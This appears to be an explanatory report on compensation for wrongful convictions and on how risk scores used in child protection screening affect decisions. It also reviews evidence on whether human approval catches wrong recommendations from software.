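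Some state compensation laws exclude people who pleaded guilty. Detention before trial makes guilty pleas more common, so a wrongly detained defendant who pleads guilty to go home may also lose the right to compensation for the conviction.

### How much, and how late

US state laws paid an average of about $70,000 for each year in prison, ranging from $3,100 in Wisconsin to $376,000 in the District of Columbia, according to *Pain, Suffering and Jury Awards* (Cohen, 2021). Texas offers $80,000 a year and an annuity, and a 2025 law in Georgia set the rate at $75,000. These amounts reflect what legislators thought the state could afford, and Cohen thinks they understate the value of a lost year.

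England, Wales and Northern Ireland cap the total compensation, which an independent assessor calculates from lost earnings and pension rights, injury, damage to reputation and disruption to family life. The *Compensation for Miscarriages of Justice (Alteration of Overall Compensation Limits) Order 2025* (2025) raised the caps in England and Wales to £1.3 million for people who spent at least ten years in custody and £650,000 for everyone else. Northern Ireland's caps were still £1 million and £500,000 when its Department of Justice asked whether to match these figures in its *Consultation on compensation for miscarriages of justice* (2026). Scotland has no cap.

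According to his MP, Mr Buckle lost more than £500,000 in income alone, so even if he had qualified, the old cap would have left nothing to compensate him for five years away from his daughter. The cap also means that people imprisoned for longer can receive less per year. Someone who receives the maximum after ten years in prison gets £130,000 a year, while someone who receives it after 28 years gets about £46,000. Justin Plummer spent 28 years in prison and missed both his parents' funerals, according to The Justice Gap's *‘How do you fix 28 years of somebody’s life wrongly taken away?’*. According to an earlier article in The Justice Gap, he was likely to receive nothing because of the innocence test.

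Money also tends to come late. Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape another man committed. He served ten years beyond his minimum term because he would not admit guilt, and a review later found that the authorities could have cleared him a decade before his release. After leaving prison, he relied on food banks and state benefits. His first compensation payment, a six-figure sum, came in early 2025, more than a year after the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction. *Father of 6 imprisoned for rape following one of UK's worst miscarriages* (Pylas, 2026) reports that Malkinson was still seeking recompense this June. He called the higher cap on payouts "insulting" (BBC, *Higher cap for payouts to wrongly jailed is insulting, says Malkinson*).

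Modjeski (2026) reports in *Province paid three men wrongfully convicted in 1973 Winnipeg homicide $4 million* that the Canadian province of Manitoba has paid $4 million each to three men wrongly convicted in 1974 of killing a restaurant worker. A fourth man, Russell Woodhouse, died in 2011, so compensation can no longer help him, although a government can still pay a dead man's family.

### The price of a lost year

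Cohen tried to estimate what a wrongful conviction costs the person convicted, using the awards and settlements of 514 Americans who successfully sued between 1992 and 2019. The average award or settlement was $6.1 million, or $1,334 for each day in prison. The first day was worth more than $50,000 and the first year $1.5 million, but the tenth year added only about $350,000.

Lost wages account for little of this money. Cohen estimates that the typical prisoner earned between $7,000 and $20,000 a year before arrest, and even the tenth year in prison is valued at more than 17 times the higher figure. Most of the money is for lost freedom, suffering, injuries and damage to later life.

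The amount awarded for each additional year may fall because the first year includes the shock and disgrace of the conviction, and because a jury chooses one total for the whole loss, which need not grow in proportion to the time served. The decline therefore does not show that the tenth year is easier to bear. A prisoner's mother might die that year, for example. Taken literally, the estimates would make it cheaper to keep one innocent man in prison for a tenth year than to imprison another for his first.

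Cohen's sample also leaves out everyone who lost a lawsuit or never brought one. Because winning usually requires proof of official wrongdoing, the awards may reflect jurors' anger at the police as well as the harm to the prisoner.

Such a price can still help a government decide what to spend on prevention. Cohen gives the example of DNA testing that costs $1 million a year and prevents one wrongful conviction. At $6.1 million per conviction, the tests would be well worth buying. But the more relevant figure is what people would pay to reduce their own risk of wrongful imprisonment, and Cohen knew of no study of this. A jury's award also doesn't show that the prisoner would have accepted imprisonment in return for the money, or that money serves the ends he had before, which was Goodin's objection to relying on compensation.

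### Offending after release

Mandery and colleagues searched criminal records for new convictions among 118 exonerees released between 1999 and 2009 in Florida, Illinois, New York and Texas. They had spent an average of 11 years in prison. By the end of the study, 45 of the exonerees (38%) had a new conviction.

Receiving compensation made no apparent difference to later convictions. About 63% of those who had received money stayed free of new convictions, compared with 62% of those who had not. A difference appeared only when the researchers divided the group by the amount received.

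| Compensation received | People | Share with a new conviction | Average number of new offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40% | 0.84 |
| Under $500,000 | 34 | 50% | 1.58 |
| $500,000 or more | 33 | 18% | 0.45 |

After the researchers adjusted for age at release and number of earlier convictions, the odds of a new conviction were about 73% lower for people with large awards than for people with none, a statistically significant difference. Smaller awards had no significant effect. Mandery and colleagues suggest that years of housing, food and medical care cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also suggest that exonerees who receive a large sum may feel that the state has at last treated them fairly, which could make them more willing to obey its laws.

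The researchers chose $500,000 as the dividing line only because it was the median award among those who received money. Only one award fell between $500,000 and $1 million, so the study mostly compares people who received less than $500,000 with people who received more than $1 million. If there is a threshold, it could lie anywhere between those two amounts.

The 38% is probably too high for exonerees in general. The researchers knew of 196 exonerations in the four states but could include only people whose date of birth or similar details they could find. For 13 of those people, they found the details in prison records because the person was back in prison.

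Another 17 came from Tulia, Texas, where a corrupt drug operation had led to dozens of false convictions. Twelve of them had new convictions. Their settlement came to about $84,500 for each year in prison, and none had served long, so all 17 were probably in the group with smaller awards. If so, 12 of the 17 people in that group who offended again were from Tulia, which may explain why people with small awards seemed to do worse than people with none. The researchers report that leaving out the Tulia cases did not change the main findings about compensation.

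Nobody assigned the awards at random, and Mandery and colleagues accept that the same determination might help someone both to win a large award and to stay out of trouble. There are other possible explanations:

- Florida refused statutory compensation to people with earlier felony convictions, who were already more likely to offend. Ten of the 17 Florida exonerees had new convictions, compared with two of the 24 in New York, which had no limit on awards. The main analysis did not adjust for the state.
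- The study used the total that each person received, without regard to when it arrived. Among those who offended again, half had done so within 27 months, and some may have been waiting for their money at the time.
- The study counted convictions, and a rich defendant can hire a better lawyer.

Large awards may well reduce crime among exonerees, since people who can pay their rent have one less reason to steal. But a clean record is weak evidence that a person has recovered. This study would count an exoneree as a success even if he never left his flat because he was afraid of the police.

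### Health, work and family

In a 2004 study, the psychiatrist Adrian Grounds assessed 18 wrongly convicted men, many of whom had no psychiatric history. Most had the kind of lasting personality change that can follow a catastrophe. Many also had other disorders, including post-traumatic stress, depression and panic attacks. Nearly all the relatives he heard from felt that the man who came home was not the same person.

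*Convicting the Innocent* (Pacholski and Anderson, 2023) examined work, health and family among 57 Canadians wrongly convicted of serious crimes. Its counts are best read as minimums because they come from 81 newspaper articles, websites and blogs, which leave out a good deal. At least 20 of the 57 had trouble finding work, and 23 had mental or physical health problems. Eight had lost children to adoption and four had divorced because of the conviction. Only five had broken the law or violated parole after release, so a study that measured only offending would have missed most of these problems.

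Pacholski and Anderson judged that 19% of the group had successfully rebuilt their lives, 21% had partly done so and 51% had not. They compared outcomes for 30 people whose compensation was also known. Seven of the 21 who had received money were judged successful, compared with one of the nine who had not. One more success among the nine would have halved the gap. The comparison is also partly circular, because receiving compensation was one of the criteria for success.

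Money was not enough for many people who were wrongly imprisoned. Among the ten with the largest awards, half did not make a successful return. Everyone who succeeded had family support, although this is partly circular, since having or starting a family also counted as success. One man received compensation but lived in near-poverty before dying of cancer, and another could never return to the career he had loved.

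Compensation may also do little to reduce other people's suspicion of exonerees. Pacholski and Anderson cite a 2020 experiment by Zanella and colleagues in which landlords answered 73% of enquiries from people with no criminal record, 46% from people with a record and 32% from exonerees. A large award could let an exoneree buy a house and avoid landlords, but it would not change how the neighbours treated him.

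None of these studies can isolate the effect of money. To do that, researchers would need to compare similar exonerees who received different amounts for reasons unrelated to their lives, such as leaving prison just before or just after a state began paying compensation. Each state has so few exonerees that such a study would probably have to combine data from several states.

Even under generous assumptions, compensation leaves much of the loss unrepaired. If it repaired half of each recipient's loss, and only 41% of exonerees received any, as in the 2008 finding, it would repair about a fifth of exonerees' total loss. The share would be smaller for everyone wrongly imprisoned, because people whose innocence is never discovered get nothing.

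### Redress for thousands of people

From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, whose faults could make a branch appear to be missing money. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and more than 200 of them went to prison. Thousands of others used their savings to cover shortfalls that did not exist.

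The first large settlement, in 2019, was £57.75 million for 555 people, but legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving about £20,000 each. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, so those convicted did not each have to prove their innocence. They could accept a fixed £600,000 or ask for individual assessment. By June 2025 the government had paid about £1 billion to more than 7,300 people across its Horizon schemes. The Law Commission contrasted this with the meanness of the ordinary scheme, according to The Justice Gap, and some sub-postmasters have received offers above the £1 million cap that then applied to everyone else.

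Compensation came too late for many sub-postmasters. Campaigners counted more than 60 who had died without full redress by early 2024, before the largest payments began. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of Horizon. At least 59 had considered suicide, and ten of them had attempted it. He also found that senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. He criticised the Post Office and its advisers for being needlessly adversarial over compensation. His recommendations included payments to close relatives, who had lost homes and marriages without ever being accused, and a permanent public body to run such schemes.

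*System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026), by the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, reports that this body still did not exist in September. The government had promised a full statement on the idea by the summer but had not made one. Claiming compensation can also add to the harm. In the committee's survey of people claiming under various state schemes, which people with complaints may have been more likely to answer, 76% had found the process distressing or retraumatising, and over half found the demands for evidence unreasonable or too difficult. A sub-postmaster who closed her shop 20 years ago, for example, is unlikely to have kept her till receipts.

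Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the same limit to repayment, although it did not imprison people. From 2015, software spread people's annual income evenly across the year, compared it with what they had reported each fortnight and treated the difference as a debt. The method was unlawful, and the government later returned about A$750 million to some 380,000 people. A first settlement added A$112 million, or roughly A$300 each before legal costs. Refunds repaired the loss fairly well for people who had paid from savings and suffered little else, but could not do so for those who had borrowed at high interest or become ill with worry. Two mothers told a royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, which would recognise some of this harm years after it happened.

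### The case for paying anyway

One Canadian exoneree, interviewed for a 2004 study by Kathryn Campbell and Myriam Denov, said that neither four million dollars nor ten million would give him back his children, or the birthdays and Christmases he had missed during 1,047 days in prison. But he also said that money would give him security, comfort and peace of mind, and that he had to accept some figure to move on. An award can pay for a home, a psychiatrist or a few years when a traumatised person doesn't have to look for work. The exonerees in that study valued compensation even more as an admission of responsibility.

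Compensation would be more useful if it were paid promptly. Exonerees often get less help on release than guilty prisoners do, because parole services exist for offenders. In a survey of 60 American exonerees cited by Mandery and colleagues, two-thirds were not financially independent. A modest sum in the first week might have kept Mr Malkinson away from food banks, but a much larger award about four years later came too late for that. According to *Miscarriages of justice victims given access to vital support*, the British government has not counted such compensation in means tests since July 2025, so his award would at least not reduce his benefits.

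A duty to pay may also prevent some mistakes. Mandery and colleagues argue that prosecutors have little financial reason to avoid wrongful convictions, and that the state can prevent them more easily than the accused can. The incentive depends on who pays. In England the money comes from the Ministry of Justice, while the mistake may have been made by a police force or a laboratory with a separate budget. Charging the agency that made the mistake would give it more reason to take care, but also more reason to resist admitting it. An innocent prisoner might then wait longer for release, so someone outside that agency would need to decide whether to reopen his case.

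## Trials of risk scores in child protection screening

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a court orders a child's removal from home, so a person approves the most serious step. But since August 2016 the county has used a software-generated risk score to help choose which families to investigate, and the court can only consider families whose cases reach it. Researchers have since run randomised trials of similar scores in other counties, which show what officials do when they see a score but are free to disregard it.

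### From a phone call to a court order

When someone reports a concern about a child, state staff classify the report. If it alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate. The other reports mostly allege neglect, and they made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). For these, a call screener recommends whether to *screen in* the report, meaning to investigate it, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

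The screener reads the allegation and the family's records, then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child in the home, the tool predicts the chance that a court will order that child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It uses earlier reports, court and jail records, other county services and birth records, but not race. The screener sees only the highest score of any child in the home, on a scale from 1 to 20. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

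Removal is also an imperfect measure of danger, because it records what officials and judges did. If they removed some children without good reason, the software learns to give similar children high scores.

For most neglect reports, the screener weighs the score as she sees fit. If a score is above 17 and the home has a child aged 16 or under, she sees a high-risk notice instead. The county then investigates by default and can drop the report only with a supervisor's explicit approval. When all scores are low and there are no young children, the software recommends against investigating, but the screener needs no special approval to investigate anyway. In 2018, according to Social Work Today, the county held that a high score requires an investigation but does not mean a child should be removed.

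| Step | Who decides | Do they see the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the report | State staff | No |
| Screening in | A county screener and supervisor | Yes, or a notice if it is very high or low |
| Investigating, for up to 60 days | An investigator in a regional office | No |
| Opening a case for services or monitoring | The investigator and another supervisor | No |
| Removing the child | A court | No |

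A high-scoring family faces an investigation unless someone agrees not to open one, which is almost the opposite of requiring prior approval. The rule therefore guards against wrongly failing to act, and relies on later steps to catch action that was unwarranted.

### Screeners who saw wrong scores

After the launch, a technical fault fed some incorrect information into the tool, so screeners sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the ones the tool should have shown. Screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely once the tool was in use, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

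Screeners could do this because they had the caller's account and could open the same records that the software used, so a high score for a family with an uneventful history might have looked odd. Someone who saw only the score would have had no reason to doubt it.

The study is less informative about serious faults, because this one affected a small share of reports and the wrong score was usually close to the right one. Screeners followed wrong scores less often, but they did not necessarily correct most of them. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that experienced workers compensated better for the errors.

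### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals (reports to the child protection agency). Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. The team could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of households, while the same screen showed no score for the rest. Families kept their original assignment if they were reported again, so the researchers could compare families for whom the score was consistently available with those for whom it was not.

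As in Allegheny, the score predicted removal within two years, but no score made investigation the default. Teams didn't have to consult it, although they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, which avoids judging child protection by its own decisions. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower when the score was available, at about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result on its own is only suggestive. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was also lower, and the corresponding probability was about 5%. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them.

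The rate of investigation stayed at about 30%. Teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. When the score was available, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when it was not. Children whom the teams did not investigate also suffered less harm later when the score was available.

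The most likely explanation is that the score summarised a family's history, so the team had more time to think about the present. The software did not use the new allegation. With the score available, teams more often mentioned in their notes siblings, custody and recent changes. The gains were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

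Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should have made investigation compulsory for the highest scores. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate later suffered far more harm than average. With the tool, their later harm was close to average, because the teams had picked out many of the children in danger. A compulsory rule would therefore have added many investigations for little benefit. The law did not allow a trial in which software decided alone, but the researchers estimated what would have happened if it had selected the highest-scoring 30% for investigation. Even under assumptions that favoured the software, it did no better than the teams using it, and it would have selected more Hispanic and low-income families.

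Grimon and Mills found no effect on removal, but this is weak evidence because only about 2% of the children entered foster care. They estimated that the trial had roughly a one in five chance of detecting even a 15% change.

### More foster placements in Northampton County

The second trial did find an increase in removals. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the experiment varied whether they received a risk score with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for children at the highest predicted risk, and changed little for those at lower risk. Access also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened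 racial disparities.

The results may differ because the score entered the process at different points. In Colorado, teams used it to decide whether to visit a family at all, and the investigators who might recommend removal did not see it. The Northampton trial concerned investigations, so the supervisors were closer to the placement decision. A high score may lead someone deciding whether to visit a family to look again at the allegation, but it may persuade someone already worried about a child to favor foster care. The Colorado trial also had few removals, so it could have missed an increase.

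The fall in later reports does not prove that the extra placements were right. A child in foster care spends less time with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might report, so even unnecessary placements would reduce reports somewhat. Services that helped families would also reduce them. Hospital records would be a better test, though even they would not capture what a child loses by leaving home. In the studies in Illinois, Michigan and Sweden, the effect of removal varied greatly with the child's age and the care available.

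### Who loses a child after the score arrives

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied removals in Allegheny County using before-and-after comparisons instead of a trial. Before the county introduced the tool, neglect referrals involving Black children were about 3.5 percentage points more likely than those involving White children to lead to a removal within three months. The researchers compared the change in this gap with the change in the gap for abuse referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score. They estimate that the tool reduced the gap for neglect referrals by 1.7 points, or 48%.

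The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from almost zero to about 3.5 points. A simpler comparison without the abuse referrals gives a more precise estimate of 1.9 points, but it cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the county that affected Black and White families differently. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, helped build the tool under contract and still work with the county, which they disclose, so a replication by people with no stake in the tool would be valuable.

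The investigators who might seek to remove a child never saw the score, and they worked in different offices from the screeners. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore conclude that the tool changed removals by changing which families the county investigated. The effect was concentrated among families with the highest scores, for whom investigation was usually the default.

Suppose, for example, that investigators visit 60% of families of a certain kind and remove a child from one in five of those they visit. If a default raises the share visited to 80%, the share of all such families losing a child rises from 12% to 16%, even though every investigator applies the same standard as before and a court approves every removal.

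The narrower racial gap seems to reflect both fewer removals of Black children and more removals of White children. In the unadjusted figures, after the tool was introduced, the removal rate fell by about 1.4 percentage points for referrals involving Black children and rose by about half a point for those involving White children, though some of this might have happened anyway. For the additional children removed, whether the removal was justified matters more than whether the gap narrowed.

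Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals that screeners had dropped but that led to the child being removed from home within six months. These fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children, which suggests that the county was missing fewer dangerous homes. But this interpretation depends on removal being proof of danger, and the researchers acknowledge that officials sometimes remove children in error. They cite a Michigan study in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A score that predicts such decisions well could reproduce their errors.

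The county also commissioned evaluations from Stanford researchers. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, found signs that the original tool helped screeners choose whom to investigate, though accuracy on another measure may have slipped slightly. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, evaluated a later version. After its introduction, the share of neglect reports that the county investigated rose by about 2 percentage points, mostly because of high-risk notices. Removals within six months of a neglect investigation fell by 2.7 points. But they also fell by 1.5 points after abuse reports, where the score was not used, so at most about 1.2 points of the fall seem specific to the cases the tool affected. The evaluators warn that they could not fully separate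 the tool's effects from those of other policy changes or the pandemic.

### A number to consider or a default to overturn

How much a score matters seems to depend on what happens if the screener ignores it. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another western US county where a technical limitation let teams see the score in morning meetings but not in the afternoon. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk children. It did not affect higher-risk cases, and the effects faded over time. Unlike Allegheny, the county had no default to keep the score influential.

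*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports, based on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, that workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they seldom changed their decision to match it, and they explained that the software relied too much on history and lacked context.

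In Allegheny, by contrast, the default reduced the racial gap in screening by 6 percentage points, or about 65%, among the highest-scoring referrals. A default can therefore correct a human bias that would remain if staff were only shown the score. But when the score is wrong, the person who notices has the burden of overriding the default.

### Complaints about the Allegheny tool

In 2022 the Associated Press published an investigation of the tool, which WHYY ran as *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. It drew on Carnegie Mellon University research that compared screeners' decisions with what would have happened if they had followed the score alone. Following the score would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and White children investigated, compared with 9 points under the screeners' actual decisions. Allegheny County objected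 to parts of the article, and its Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page also links to a response in which the Carnegie Mellon researchers corrected the article's account of their work.

Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the comparison is purely theoretical because the county never meant the software to decide alone. They instead compare screeners using the tool with screeners before it existed. The two findings are compatible because screeners with the score may treat families more equally than either the software or the screeners would alone, as Grimon and Mills found in Colorado.

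Other complaints concern disability. In January 2023, Ho and Burke reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* that the US Justice Department was examining the tool for possible discrimination. One complaint came from Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities and whose baby daughter the county had removed. ABC17 News reported that they wondered whether the tool had singled them out. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* says their lawyer filed or assisted with similar claims for two other families, involving mental health conditions and addiction.

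An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, described by Youth Today, found that a family's use of county mental health and other behavioural services could add up to three points to a child's score. Three points can raise a score from 15, which screeners may weigh at their discretion, to 18, which makes investigation the default. Use of these services may well be statistically linked to removal, but parents who learn that asking for help could lead to an investigation have a reason not to ask. Measures of the tool's accuracy would not capture the loss to their children.

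Most families can't tell whether a score affected them. In an Associated Press article on the Pulitzer Center's site, the lawyer Robin Frank said that many people don't know the county uses the tool. A family that doesn't know about the score can't point out that it is based on someone else's criminal record.

### What an investigation does to a family

An investigation can harm a family even if it only gathers facts. The investigator enters the home, questions the child, and may speak to relatives and teachers, and the parents know that she could recommend taking their child away. Haim and Vaithianathan call a needless investigation burdensome and often stigmatising. Any teachers she contacted will still know about it after the case is closed.

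An investigation can also leave a lasting record. The Allegheny tool counts past referrals and contact with child protection, so an investigation that finds nothing may still help raise the family's score next time. Since 2018, Pennsylvania has let counties keep records in their own databases after the state has deleted them from its own. A needless investigation can therefore cause irreversible harm in the sense used here, though usually much less than removing a child from home.

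Investigations can also protect children. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, compared children whose scores fell just above and just below the cutoff for investigation by default. Their families should be similar, except that those above the cutoff were more likely to be investigated. In the following two months, children just above the cutoff had fewer injuries and more preventive health care. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail. Jailing a parent may protect a child from violence, but it may also deprive a child of a parent who posed no danger. The researchers attribute the health gains to the investigation itself, not to removals or to the parents' imprisonment. Two months is too short to show whether the family's fear and distrust last.

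More than a third of American children go through an investigation by the age of 18, so even a modest harm from each one adds up to a large total. In Allegheny, about 9% of investigated neglect referrals led to a removal within three months. Suppose the county investigates 1,000 families and removes children from 92. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 5% of those removals are wrong, that half of the other 908 investigations are needless, and that a wrongful removal does 100 times as much harm as a needless investigation. The five or so wrongful removals would then do about as much total harm as the 454 needless investigations. A county that counted only removals could miss a large part of its score's effects.

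### Plans for wider use

In November 2025 a presidential order directed the US health department to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI in child welfare, with a deadline in May 2026. Its stated purposes included recruiting foster carers and matching them with children, so it did not specifically call for risk scores on hotlines. The think tank FREOPP argued in a 2026 paper for using predictive tools to identify children who may be in danger. It notes that Allegheny's tool is associated with 23% fewer child deaths and near-deaths. The tool may not have caused this difference, because such events are rare and the county changed other policies in the same years.

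According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024*, agencies received 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 fiscal year and screened in 47.1% of them. If that share rose by 2 percentage points, as the share for neglect reports did in Allegheny, agencies would carry out about 87,000 more investigations or similar responses a year. The Colorado tool cost only about $280,000 over two years, so a county may find it easier to buy the software than to hire enough people to discuss each case as the Colorado teams did.

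### Where to require approval

A person could approve the score, the investigation or the removal. Approving each score would achieve little. The software combines hundreds of pieces of information, and in Colorado it did not show workers the reasons for a score, so an approver could seldom tell whether a score of 16 should have been 13. A fault like Allegheny's also affects many families at once. The county would be more likely to find such a fault by regularly recalculating a sample of scores from the original records and comparing them with the scores screeners saw.

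The decision to investigate is a better point for human approval because screeners can consider what the caller has just said, which the software doesn't take into account. Approval also need not take long, since about three-quarters of the discussions in Colorado lasted less than 15 minutes. Allegheny already involves a supervisor, but its default is to investigate high-scoring families, and she must explicitly approve only a decision not to. The county could instead ask her to record a reason either way, so that nobody investigates a family just because that is the default. It should not make investigations much harder to start, since they seem to have made children just above the cutoff safer.

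Human approval is still necessary before a child is removed, except perhaps in an emergency, because the largest irreversible loss occurs at that stage. But a judge at that stage can only decide whether the evidence about one family justifies taking the child. She can't see the similar families that nobody visited. If using a score leads to far more investigations in one neighbourhood than in another, she could decide every case correctly and still remove children mostly from the neighbourhood investigated more.

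Her approval is also a weaker check if the score has influenced the people who prepared the case. Allegheny avoids this by hiding the score from investigators. Later reports fell in Northampton's trial, which gives some reason to show the score to supervisors, but their agreement with a high score is then no longer independent evidence that it was right. A county that wants both benefits could ask the investigator to record her own view of the danger before she or her supervisor sees the score. It could tell the family about the score at the same point, so the parents could challenge a mistake in their records before the case reached court.

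## Whether human approval stops wrongful actions

The case for prior approval depends on *q*, the share of wrongful actions that an approver stops. Experimenters can measure *q* because they know which recommendations are wrong. Agencies seldom know this about their own cases, so their records mostly show how often officials agreed with the software.

### Experiments with bad advice

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment from autumn 2021 in which Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students saw short profiles of these people and could take an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers made the two sources' advice almost identical and told the students that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.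 Students who had to accept the estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Letting students adjust the estimate raised this share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions.

The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to change an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did change a bad estimate, they tended to change it by less, whereas an approver is meant to catch and correct bad estimates. This is probably because a short profile gave them little to check an estimate against, so a bad one looked much like a good one.

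Professionals with better evidence also follow bad advice. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. The researchers reported that radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced were correct about 45% of the time and the least experienced about 20%, although they could all see the mammogram.

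Explaining a recommendation may not help the person reviewing it. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and added a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

A larger experiment, published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If they had been catching unfair advice, they should have followed it less often, although the experiment doesn't give a detection rate for individual mistakes. Bias may also be harder to catch than other errors,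 because a recruiter who turns down one woman can't see from her file that the software marks down women in general.

Officials with real cases might do better than these participants. They can open other records or call the person concerned, and they may have to answer for a mistake. The Allegheny call screeners, who had the caller's account, were less likely to follow risk scores that were wrong. But officials might also do worse, because people in an experiment know they are being studied and see many errors in a short time. Twelve of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the mammogram experiment were wrong. An official who has read 300 sound proposals in a row has less reason to expect a mistake in the next one. The experiments therefore can't give a value of *q* for a benefits office, but they give good reason not to assume it is close to 1.

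### What an acceptance rate can show

Suppose software proposes 1,000 detentions and 50 are wrong. In one office, officials refuse 40 proposals, all of them wrong, which stops 80% of the mistakes. In another, officials also refuse 40, but only 10 of those are wrong, so they stop 20% of the mistakes and block 30 correct detentions. Both offices accept 96% of the proposals.

To tell the offices apart, someone has to find out which proposals were wrong. An agency could have experts re-examine a random sample of approved cases, or it could plant errors, as airports do when they add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A benefits office could mix old cases with known errors into its officials' work and make sure that no decision on them took effect. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share that officials catch.

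### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that provide for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty, including the GDPR, restrict decisions made solely by software. The rest mostly stress that staff should keep their discretion or take a meaningful part in the decision. He concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require.

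He also argues that the policies can do harm. A promise that officials will catch mistakes makes it easier for an agency to adopt software that the public would otherwise reject. When an official misses a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame her.

Promising human approval could lead to more mistakes even if approvers do fairly well. Suppose officials working without software make 20 mistakes in every 1,000 cases. The software makes 50, and an approver stops 40% of them, so 30 remain. If the agency would never have bought the software without the promise of human approval, the promise has led to ten more mistakes per 1,000 cases.

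Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. An agency would have to explain why the algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that it improves officials' decisions and that the planned oversight works. The agency would publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until a democratic review had approved it. It could not use an algorithm that violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, even if an official checked every case.

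One reply is that unreliable approval can still be worth having. An official who stops a quarter of wrongful detentions spares the people who would have been detained a loss that nobody can repair later. This answers the complaint that approvers miss too much, but not the worry that their presence gets bad software adopted. Evidence from the Colorado trial, which was not yet available to Green, also suggests that a system can be built around what people do well. Social workers who were free to disregard a risk score chose families at least as well as the software would have alone.

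His proposed democratic review before adoption cannot catch a clerk's error in next year's records, so an agency would still need someone to look at individual cases. The review may also protect people poorly if voters don't sympathise with them. A public that wants more deportations might approve a system that detains too many people, most of whom can't vote.

The EDPS agrees that human oversight should not excuse defective software, but focuses on how to make oversight effective. It takes four conditions from a 2024 study by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have a way to intervene, access to the information needed to judge the system's output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair.

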